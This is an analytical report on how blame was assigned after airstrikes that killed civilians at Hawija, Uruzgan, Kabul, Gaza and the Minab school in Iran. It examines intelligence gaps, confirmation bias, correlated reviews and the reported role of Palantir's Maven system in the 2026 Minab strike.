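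A strike at the fifth level rates "5 Low" if it is likely to damage buildings but kill no civilians. If civilians are still at risk, it rates "5 High" and planners must estimate how many would die. They take the population density from tables and multiply it by 1.0 close to the target or 0.25 further out, so eight people further out would count as two. The commander compares the total with a limit that political leaders have set. For the US-led coalition fighting ISIS in 2015, the limit was zero.

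The US manual stated that the method "does not account for secondary explosions", which occur when a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target, because nobody could consistently measure or predict them. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the formula, since engineers can test how far a bomb throws fragments but not the unknown contents of a shed. The manual left this risk to the commander's experience and judgement. A busy reader may mistakenly take an estimate of zero deaths to cover the whole strike, when it covers only the direct effects of the bombs.

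The factory at Hawija was in an industrial zone with three residential districts around it. Planners first chose five 500-pound-class bombs, which apparently rated 5 High, then switched to one of these and five 250-pound bombs that threw fewer fragments. They now estimated that a daytime strike would kill one civilian, a guard, and that a night strike would kill none. The change reduced the danger to neighbours from the bombs themselves, but not from the explosives stored in the sheds, a danger the program did not measure.

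The planners knew the factory contained explosives. Surveillance had detected homemade explosives there about six times in April and May, but the records did not give quantities. When two Dutch F-16s bombed the factory around midnight on 2 June, the secondary explosion caused damage far beyond the site. The US military's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015) counted 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged.

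The Intercept (2022) reported that the American chief of targets wrote afterwards that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". But a rough estimate would have been more useful than none. If one bomb factory in 50 held enough explosives to kill 70 neighbours, the average toll would be 1.4 deaths per strike, above the coalition's limit. The true rate may be much lower. Central Command told the Dutch committee that Hawija was an outlier among decades of strikes on bomb factories, but the committee noted that nobody had systematically analysed the earlier strikes that Dutch officials cited as experience.

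### How far the Dutch relied on American intelligence

Each country in the coalition could refuse a strike through an officer called a red card holder. The Netherlands had two, both pilots, at the air headquarters in Qatar. They saw only part of the intelligence behind a target, because the Americans restricted much of it to the "Five Eyes", a group that also includes Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Dutch legal adviser was in Jordan, and no Dutch intelligence specialist joined the pilots until 2016. Denmark had a lawyer and an intelligence officer in Qatar from the start. When the Danes refused a strike, it was usually because their intelligence officer thought the evidence was poor.

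The CIA had agreed that ISIS probably ran the factory but noted a risk of collateral damage because of the "adjacent residential neighborhood", according to the US military's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*. The red card holders did not know of this comment, and one of them told the Sorgdrager committee that there was no residential area within a few hundred metres. The committee found no deliberate attempt to keep the comment from the Dutch, since coalition members routinely work without seeing one another's sources. The commander of the Dutch detachment said that if the Americans considered a target good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

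The red card holders did make one change, to the timing of the strike. The Americans had scheduled it for 9 p.m., but the Dutch refused to carry it out before midnight because people would be outside in the evening to cool off. The delay was sensible and may have saved lives near the factory, but it could not protect people asleep in the surrounding houses from the larger explosion.

### How the committee and the governments divided the fault

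The committee mainly concluded that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives and that this had led to the deaths. It also criticised decision-makers. In a later addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) summarised its view that the responsible American commander had knowingly taken a risk, because he had little intelligence and there were homes nearby. The Netherlands had also knowingly taken a risk by staffing its post in Qatar without a lawyer or an intelligence officer. Both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone, where displaced families had taken shelter. The committee thought the red card holders had acted carefully.

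The US investigation had reached a milder conclusion, that civilian deaths were probable but the strike was "properly conducted" under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The committee's criticism of the commander deserves more weight than its headline finding about intelligence. Missing intelligence explains why the size of the explosion surprised everyone, but not why the strike went ahead when planners knew there were explosives and did not know how much. There was a case for accepting that risk, because ISIS car bombs were killing many people. Jumaa Inad, an Iraqi commander who later became defence minister, told the committee he would have approved the strike even if he had foreseen the result. But whether to accept the risk was a command decision, and better surveillance alone would not have settled it.

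In May 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had made an additional assessment of possible secondary explosions before the strike. The committee found no evidence of this assessment. Central Command said it used such experts only for sensitive targets like chemical plants, and the red card holders said they had not made an assessment either.

The Dutch government apologised in March 2025 and promised improvements. Just Security noted the committee's finding that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on Hawija and could not verify what the Americans gave them. In January 2026 the defence minister apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. That wording places the fault mainly with American intelligence and leaves out the Dutch decision about staffing.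 Two months later the Netherlands admitted that a 2016 strike in Mosul, also based on American intelligence, had killed seven civilians, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

### When several checks amount to one

Suppose a target file lists the wrong building and each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of missing the error. If three reviewers use separate sources, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If they all rely on the same database, and miss the error only when the database is wrong, the chance stays at one in ten no matter how many reviewers are added.

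Most real reviews fall somewhere in between. In the last column of the table, the shared database causes a miss in 8% of cases, and each reviewer's own mistakes bring the total to 10%. The figures are the number of faulty files, out of 1,000, that would get through.

| Number of reviews | Separate sources | One shared database | Shared database plus individual slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
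| 2 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 80 |

A second reviewer catches most of the slips, but a third adds almost nothing. Asking someone who knows the city would help much more. If that person recognised the error only half the time, the number of faulty files would fall from 80 to 40.

Repeated reviews also create false confidence when they rely on the same source. Suppose one file in 100 is wrong to begin with, and each review passes every correct file but also passes one wrong file in ten. A file that has passed three independent reviews then has about a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong. If all three reviews use the same database and miss the same errors, the chance is about one in 1,000. A commander who wrongly assumes the reviews were independent will underestimate the risk a hundredfold. This is why a site could pass repeated checks at Belgrade and, apparently, at Minab in 2026,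 where a record was outdated.

Hawija fits the pattern less well. Several US agencies vetted the target separately, and the CIA had four human sources, so the claim that ISIS was making bombs there had some independent support. None of those agencies supplied a figure for the quantity of explosives. Participants in two coalition meetings, an American approval board and the Dutch red card holders then considered the strike within four days, but none of them had a separate source on the quantity. Independent checks on what a building is can therefore still leave every reviewer without the information needed to predict the effects of bombing it.

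### Why institutions take the blame for bad intelligence

An outdated record is rarely one person's fault. Dozens of people could have reported that the Chinese embassy had moved, and none of them had clearly failed at an assigned task. In such cases, blaming an institution is often accurate.

Secrecy also protects individuals. The House committee agreed with the administration not to name the people or units involved in the Belgrade bombing. Censors removed the chief of targets' name from the Hawija documents. The Sorgdrager committee identified Lieutenant General Terry, then the coalition's commander, as the officer who approved the target, but a Dutch inquiry had no jurisdiction to discipline an American general.

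Dutch individuals came under scrutiny largely for what they reported after the strike. False statements, like mistyped coordinates, are easier to trace to a person than a gap in intelligence. The committee found that former defence minister Jeanine Hennis had repeatedly misinformed parliament, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). In March 2025 the ministry found video from the morning after the strike that it had told the committee no longer existed. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) told parliament that the footage showed destruction in the neighbouring residential districts and led to a separate inquiry into the detachment commander's conduct.

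Dixon told the House hearing that a pilot's split-second mistake arouses compassion, whereas a mistake made over weeks of planning "demands that we do better". By that standard, senior planners should face closer scrutiny than crews under fire. Tenet attributed the faults in the Belgrade databases to intelligence agencies diverting staff and attention to current operations for too long. The public account did not identify the managers who made those choices.

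## Who was blamed when people misread live video?

The planners behind the Belgrade and Hawija strikes worked from target files. In three other strikes, people chose the target while watching it on live drone video and misread what they saw. These strikes were in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, Kabul in 2021 and Gaza in 2024. The cameras worked and, according to the published findings, no software labelled anyone an enemy. These cases are a baseline for judging more automated strikes because they show how badly people can interpret video on their own. Reviewers of the Kabul and Gaza strikes cited confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief and explain away whatever does not.

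### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan police and soldiers landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They overheard radio calls telling fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, a gunship crew spotted vehicles driving towards the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada took over watching the vehicles.

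The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory, lists among them students, shopkeepers, people with medical appointments and men hoping for work in Iran. The Predator crew followed them for more than three hours. The crew took their stop for dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed they had left them in the vehicles.

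Analysts in Florida were watching the same video and doubted much of this, but they could not speak to the troops at Khod. They could only type messages to the Predator crew and to a Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar. The Predator's pilot then chose what to radio to the air controller beside the ground commander. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, traces the analysts' warnings through the investigation file.

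| Local time | Contrary information | Who held it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child, then two, beside a vehicle | Analysts in Florida | The crew scoffed, and the pilot radioed "two possible children" |
| About 7:10 | The vehicles were too far from the troops to be outflanking them | The lead analyst in Florida | The crew's coordinator dismissed it, and the pilot never passed it on |
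| After 7:30 | Two possible children, later revised to one adolescent | Analysts in Florida | The controller replied that an armed 12- or 13-year-old was "just as dangerous" |
| After 8:00 | No sign of hostile intent, and a distance of 12.8 km | A military lawyer at Kandahar | His commander decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched, but the ground commander did not know |

At 8:46 two Army helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The first report of women came within six minutes and the first of children within 25 (Holder, 2021, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*). Nobody found any weapons. Village elders named 23 dead, while the military's investigators could identify only 15 or 16.

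The ground commander had authorised the attack as self-defence against an imminent threat. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but the lieutenant leading the helicopters thought they would need at least a couple of hours. The vehicles had also moved further from Khod during the morning. One investigator put them about 5.5 km away when the gunship crew first saw them and 15 km away when they were hit, while Holder gives the final distance as 21 km. Even so, the US rules of engagement allowed for the commander's view, because under them imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

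### How McHale divided the fault in Uruzgan

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, appointed Major General Timothy McHale to investigate. McHale found fault at nearly every level. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the Predator crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. Command posts failed to analyse the situation or pass the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were harmless. The ground commander was patient but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

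In the recorded conversations, one of McHale's investigators found 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which they had altered the analysts' assessments to fit. McHale blamed a "Top Gun" mentality. The crew's squadron commander disputed the finding. He said the eager talk had stayed on the intercom and had not affected what the pilot told the troops. He also argued that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the crew arrived.

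The second point is a good one, because the controller and the gunship crew had already been discussing the vehicles as a target, and the Predator crew inherited that belief. The first is hard to accept, because the pilot changed "children" to "possible children" and withheld the analyst's judgement about the route. The ground commander relied on these reports, and both changes gave him less reason to doubt the target.

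The Kandahar headquarters had the same video on a large screen. The officer in charge overnight had held the post for three weeks, and his commander called him "barely adequate". He did not wake his superiors and made no entry in the log for about two hours. Colonel Gus Benton, higher up the chain of command at Bagram, telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike because he believed the vehicles were still heading for Khod. He had not looked at a map. When an investigator showed him that an icon in the corner of the video gave the direction of travel, Benton conceded that he had missed it.

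McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and gave two junior officers a milder admonishment. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale could not recommend discipline for the Predator crew because he was leading an Army investigation and they belonged to the Air Force. McChrystal could only ask the Air Force to investigate them. The US Air Force (2010) said it would address the findings and pointed out that its drones had not fired in this case. The helicopter crews had fired based on an understanding of the situation that the drone crew helped to create.

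McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he did find that the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's orders to limit civilian deaths. Holder thinks this shows the problem with judging a strike by its legality. In his reading, the crew spent the morning collecting the evidence the rules required for a lawful strike (weapons, adult men, a threatening manoeuvre) and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be ordinary travellers. He adds that the investigators were uninterested in that omission. This last charge goes too far, since McHale's team catalogued the crew's resistance to other explanations line by line. But Holder's main point holds, because the investigation found that the rules permitted the attack even though every passenger was a civilian.

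McHale also wanted the military to stop using the phrase "military-age male", because it implied that any adult man was a fighter. McChrystal agreed and ordered new training for units and their command posts.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and about 170 civilians. US forces expected another attack from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and had intelligence that it would use a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, drone operators followed one around the city for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. When he pulled in at his home, a drone crew fired a missile that killed him and nine others. Vergun reported in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul* that seven of the ten dead were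 children.

The military defended the strike for more than two weeks. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called it a mistake and took responsibility at a briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then had Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, review the first inquiry and consider who should be held accountable for the deaths.

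Said presented his conclusions on 3 November after interviewing 29 people. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of law or criminal negligence. He did not question the original intelligence. He told reporters, in remarks that Janes quoted, that the mistake was in tying it to a particular house and car, and that "there's an art to that".

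The clearest contrary evidence was a child who appeared on the video a few minutes before the launch, as NZ Herald reported. The people with the live feed did not act on it. Said recommended better ways to guard against confirmation bias, share information during a strike and check for civilians beforehand.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, left discipline to commanders. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, recommended punishing nobody, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation that December. McKenzie had publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, so he was an awkward choice to advise on punishment. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process.

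The New York Times sued Central Command for the first inquiry's file and in January 2023 reported on 66 partly censored pages. The pages contained examples of the bias that Said had described only in general terms. Analysts had decided that a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully someone handled it, and they had interpreted the car's wandering route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. The pages also showed that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Central Command's first public statement had mentioned no indications of civilian casualties. The people who had misread the driver therefore recognised part of the mistake quickly, but their superiors delayed admitting it.

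### Honest error or faulty method?

Said defended the people involved, arguing that they were acting three days after a massacre and "had a genuine belief that there was an imminent threat", and that the result was a mistake but "not negligence". He repeatedly warned reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called very unusual.

Critics thought he had defined the problem too narrowly. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his own account raised profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The Intercept (2021) said the strike had exposed how weak the evidence for a killing often was. Daphne Eviatar, in Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), blamed military leaders for not addressing long-standing problems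 in procedure and analysis.

One disagreement is over how much of the error time pressure explains. It explains why people missed a child in the last few minutes much better than it explains why they misread Ahmadi's whole working day as a bomb plot. The people deciding whether to fire had to hurry because they thought a bomb was on its way to a crowded airport. But the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber formed over eight hours, and in that time someone could have been assigned to argue that he was not.

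Another question is whether linking intelligence to a target counts as part of the method. Said treated the intelligence as sound and its link to one car as faulty, but making such links is most of what drone surveillance is for. If that work is an art, as he put it, commanders were relying on it to approve strikes even though no one had published its error rate.

Long surveillance can make people too sure. Suppose the odds that a driver leaving a suspect house is a bomber are 1 to 100. A bomber would do something suspicious-looking, such as load a bag carefully, 90% of the time, and an ordinary driver would do so 60% of the time. Each such sighting multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After five independent sightings, the odds are about 7.6 to 100, so the driver is still innocent in roughly 13 cases out of 14. An analyst who counts five suspicious acts without asking how often ordinary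 drivers do the same will greatly overestimate the chance that the driver is a bomber.

Said was right that one strike cannot condemn every other, but this one was not the first of its kind. Eleven years earlier, McHale had described a crew that explained away contrary evidence, and the Air Force had received his report. The "honest error" defence is therefore fairly convincing for the analysts, who were doing a job that others had designed, but much less so for the commanders responsible for the design. A sincere belief rules out deliberate killing of civilians but not negligence, which depends on how carefully people formed the belief. Outsiders could not check Said's judgement on that because his full report stayed classified.

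### The aid convoy in Gaza

World Central Kitchen, a charity that feeds people in wars and disasters, planned its delivery of 1 April 2024 with an Israeli office that coordinates aid. The charity gave the office details of the route and vehicles, and photographs of the staff. That night Israeli drones hit three of the charity's cars and killed seven people. One of them, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, and her government sent Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to examine Israel's response. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

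Binskin found that the coordination office and Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, both had the convoy's plan. But the details were in an annex that Southern Command distributed some hours after the main order, and they never reached the brigade or the drone operators watching the convoy.

As the aid trucks drove to a warehouse, a locally hired guard on top of one fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, took this as a sign that Hamas had hijacked the aid. The brigade raised its concern with the coordination office, which could not reach the convoy and tried the charity's US headquarters. A worker at the warehouse eventually told headquarters over WhatsApp that the guards had "fake guns". Messages were apparently still going back and forth after the first missile hit.

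The brigade's officers saw two to four gunmen among 15 to 20 people at the warehouse and asked for permission to attack the escort vehicles. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander also directed that there be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed this on to his chief of staff.

The group then split up. The guards drove north, and one drone operator followed them for about three minutes and saw up to four gunmen get out at another warehouse. The charity's cars drove west towards the coast. An operator thought he had seen someone put a gun into one of them. Officers later said, in a briefing reported by Michigan Public (2024), that it was apparently a bag. The charity's logos on the car roofs did not show up on camera at night.

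The brigade had just watched the gunmen leave in a different vehicle. That should have prompted it to check again who was in the other cars, although the supposed gun meant that they might still be a threat. Instead, staff officers decided that the situation had changed since the division commander's instruction and that the cars were now legitimate targets. A strike in that zone needed the division commander's approval. Between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m., drones hit the three cars one after another, as survivors of each strike moved to the next car. Binskin thought that one person probably died in the first car, two in the second and four in the third.

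The Israeli military's fact-finding team finished in under 72 hours, before it had spoken to the charity. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the strikes "a grave mistake" that seriously violated orders and standard procedures. The chief of the general staff dismissed the major and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, from their posts. He formally reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. The penalties came within four days and reached a major general, much faster and higher up than in most of the cases in this report.

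Binskin called the response timely, appropriate and mostly sufficient. He concluded that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity and that some confirmation bias had probably made the misidentification worse. He also faulted Israel's public statement for leaving out the undelivered plan and the guards' separate car. In his view, it also failed to distinguish the first strike, which was a misidentification, from the second and third, which broke the rules because nobody identified the target again before firing.

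The deputy leader of the Australian Greens, Mehreen Faruqi, called Binskin's report a whitewash and stressed that he had no investigative powers, in Australian Greens' *Binskin’s report whitewashes Israeli attack on World Central Kitchen aid workers* (2024). Binskin acknowledged this limit himself, but most of what the public knows about the failures inside the brigade comes from him.

### The decision not to prosecute

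More than two years later, in August 2026, Israel's chief military prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation. The Military Advocate General had stepped aside because of a past professional acquaintance with one of the people involved. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) acknowledged "serious failures" but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime, because the officers had seen a series of suspicious signs.

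The published reasons fit poorly with what Binskin had reported:

- They stress that the cars left their agreed route by going south. Binskin found that the officers had decided to strike before the cars turned south.
- They place the armed guards in the charity's own vehicles. Binskin described the guards on the trucks and then in a separate car.
- They do not mention the division commander's instruction or the failure to identify the second and third cars afresh.

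The last omission is the most serious. Suspicious signs at the warehouse may explain why officers fired at the first car, but by Binskin's estimate six of the seven victims died in the two later strikes, which the military itself had found broke its rules. Breaking the rules is not automatically a crime, but the test at this stage was only reasonable suspicion, and the announcement doesn't explain why those two strikes failed to meet it.

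In DFAT's *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy* (2026), Australia, Canada and Britain called the decision "shameful" and complained that it came without further explanation. Legal Action Worldwide (2026), a legal charity, argued that the failings and disobeyed orders found in 2024 should have been enough to open a criminal case. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the Israeli account altogether, saying that the military had known its team's movements and identities in advance and could see the marked cars clearly. The military did have that information in advance, but Binskin's evidence suggests that the officers who chose the target did not, which makes the failure to deliver the plan to them at least as important as the misread bag.

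### What the recordings could settle

Video shows what people could have seen, but investigators also need a record of their conversation to establish how they interpreted it and who objected. The Uruzgan file, about 2,000 pages that the Defense Department released in 2011, includes both the video and a transcript of nearly everything the Predator crew said. Without that transcript, the change from "children" to "possible children" would probably have gone unnoticed. Binskin watched 90 minutes of unedited footage from Gaza, but it had no sound. He could check what the operators saw, but he had to rely largely on the Israeli military for what the brigade's officers had thought and said.

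Good recordings of one group can also draw attention away from others, much as the tapes on the Vincennes captured the junior sailors' keystrokes but not the captain's. In Uruzgan, the ground commander testified that shortly before the attack he told Kandahar he was about to clear the helicopters to fire. The officer on duty there insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had known. McHale's team could not establish who was right, because the transcripts it received of the ground team's reports to Kandahar ended at 6:50, almost two hours before the helicopters fired.

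## Who is being blamed for the Minab school strike?

In Uruzgan, Kabul and Gaza, the attackers watched their targets on video, and investigators could later watch the same footage. The crews who fired cruise missiles at Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 could not see the target. They depended on planners, who depended on a record that listed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A US general has investigated the strike, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about who was at fault comes from anonymous officials. The software's maker has denied responsibility, and a UN mission has accused the United States of a war crime.

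### Two missiles and about 156 dead

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran that morning, a Saturday, which is a school day there. The school announced it was closing, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children, according to Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths in war. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap, in which the principal moved pupils to the prayer room and called their parents before the second missile struck there. Cruise missiles usually fly for many minutes, so the second was probably in the air before the first landed. In Gaza, by contrast, officers could have looked again between the strikes on the aid convoy.

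Iranian state media at first reported 168 deaths. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, which looks for independent sources for each name, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. These figures are probably close to the truth, because Iran lowered its toll despite having an interest in a high one, and an outside group reached almost the same number. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught both boys and girls, though many reports call it a girls' school. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the pupils were boys, whose classrooms were on the ground floor.

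The evidence points to a US missile, though President Donald Trump told reporters in March that he thought Iran had hit the school with one of its own inaccurate weapons. Specialists identified the missile in a video filmed opposite the base as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), from the activist site YAC News. On 11 March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that a US "targeting error" had led to the deaths. Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that US missiles had hit the school, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026).

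### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of the naval compound. It was later walled off and given separate entrances, but the US targeting database never reflected the change. Reporters have reconstructed much of what followed from anonymous sources. The main accounts are Bloomberg's, which Torpey summarises, and Cohen's for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described several of the reported failures in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command.

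| When | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst noted that the site had changed, but used a tool with no link to the targeting database | Press reports on the unreleased inquiry |
| After 2019 | Analysts reviewed the site several more times and nobody corrected the database | Press reports that the senators cited |
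| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets was badly out of date | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| Before the launch | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| First 24 hours | US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, which left less time for extra checks | Published strike totals; anonymous sources on the effect |

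The targeting database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its content by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The analyst's note was therefore overlooked in the same way as the 1997 report that gave the Chinese embassy's correct address in Belgrade. In both cases, the government had the right information, but the people choosing targets did not look where it was stored.

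Old satellite imagery was also part of the problem, though its age may explain less than it seems to. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, two years after the walls went up. An image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the reported age is right, the imagery should have shown a school to anyone who looked closely for one. The later reviewers probably began with a database entry that listed the site as a naval facility and saw nothing that obviously contradicted it. Albergotti (2026) similarly argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt the entry.

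The analyst's note and the warnings about old data lead to different conclusions about blame. The note was about this site but never reached the people who assembled the strike, which is a fault in the databases and in the intelligence agencies that maintained them. The warnings were apparently more general, but according to CNN, senior commanders knew about them and approved the strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the reason was "expediency", meaning the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If they are right, better databases would not necessarily have changed the commanders' choice.

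How bad a choice it was depends partly on how long checking would have taken. If a fresh look at each site took half an hour, re-examining the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or about a week for ten analysts. The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Rechecking all of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces had struck by the end of the first month would have taken much longer, but planners did not need to finish that before the first day. They could have begun with the sites they meant to hit first, especially fixed ones.

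US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the opening day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it at Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven system, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had let targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could already barely find people to do the work.

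The cuts to civilian protection removed another possible check by reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams saw the Minab file before the missiles were launched. It is impossible to know whether a full team would have caught the mistake. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets in depth, but they might not have needed to, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Someone assigned to look for schools beside the first day's targets could have found it without secret intelligence.

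### What the Maven Smart System did

The data company Palantir makes Maven, the decision-support system that Central Command used in Iran. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. The program can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes US forces had carried out in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

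According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti described a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. He reported that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed base like the one at Minab would probably have come from a list the United States had compiled over decades.

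The account that officials gave Bloomberg could fit both versions. They said staff entered the Minab site, already catalogued as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. People had mislabeled the building years earlier. On this account, Maven used that label to help decide when to attack, but did not find the site or misidentify the school as a barracks from an image. It is not publicly known whether Claude handled this record.

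Maven also did not flag the record as out of date. Some users at Central Command had expected it to catch stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, the officials said, though it is not clear why. A reviewer who believes the software has looked for old records could spend less time looking for them, and a record nobody has checked could then appear to have passed two reviews.

The military had software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes over time. Albergotti's sources said the common practice was for human reviewers to request this comparison when they noticed an anomaly. Whether anyone requested it for Minab is unknown. This practice makes sense if the comparison is slow or expensive, but it offers little protection against an error that looks normal, because reviewers who see nothing odd about a site won't request the comparison.

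CNN's sources said the warnings about old data were in "critical databases", but it is still unclear whether Maven also displayed them. If Maven showed the warnings next to its recommendation, commanders saw them and carried on, and the software deserves little of the blame. If Maven showed only a ranked list without them, its design hid a reason for doubt from some of the people who used the list. Some people may have known about the problem while others did not, because a senior commander may have had a general briefing about old intelligence while a junior planner saw only the screen. Investigators could settle whether Maven displayed the warnings by reconstructing what each person's screen showed.

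### How the rival accounts divide the fault

None of the main public accounts names an individual. They also use different kinds of evidence, as the table shows.

| Account | Main fault | Place of fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others, to Semafor (March) | People missed changes in imagery and public information about the school | Intelligence | Mostly anonymous interviews |
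| Sources, to CNN (July) | Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Command decisions | Anonymous interviews |
| Officials, to Bloomberg (September) | Bad intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on Maven | Intelligence; operators; perhaps training | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
| Palantir (September) | Not its software, and not its data | Intelligence, by implication | Company statement |
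| UN mission (September) | The United States failed to verify the target and was reckless | Command decisions, though it blamed the state | Interviews, imagery and video, without US help |

Albergotti's Semafor account, published less than three weeks after the strike, usefully corrected many people's suspicion that AI had picked the school by itself. His sources argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have exposed it. That is plausible, but nobody had set the software to perform such a check. Their argument also raises the awkward question of why the military had apparently not used the system it had bought, which could process huge amounts of data, to check whether any of the first day's targets was a school.

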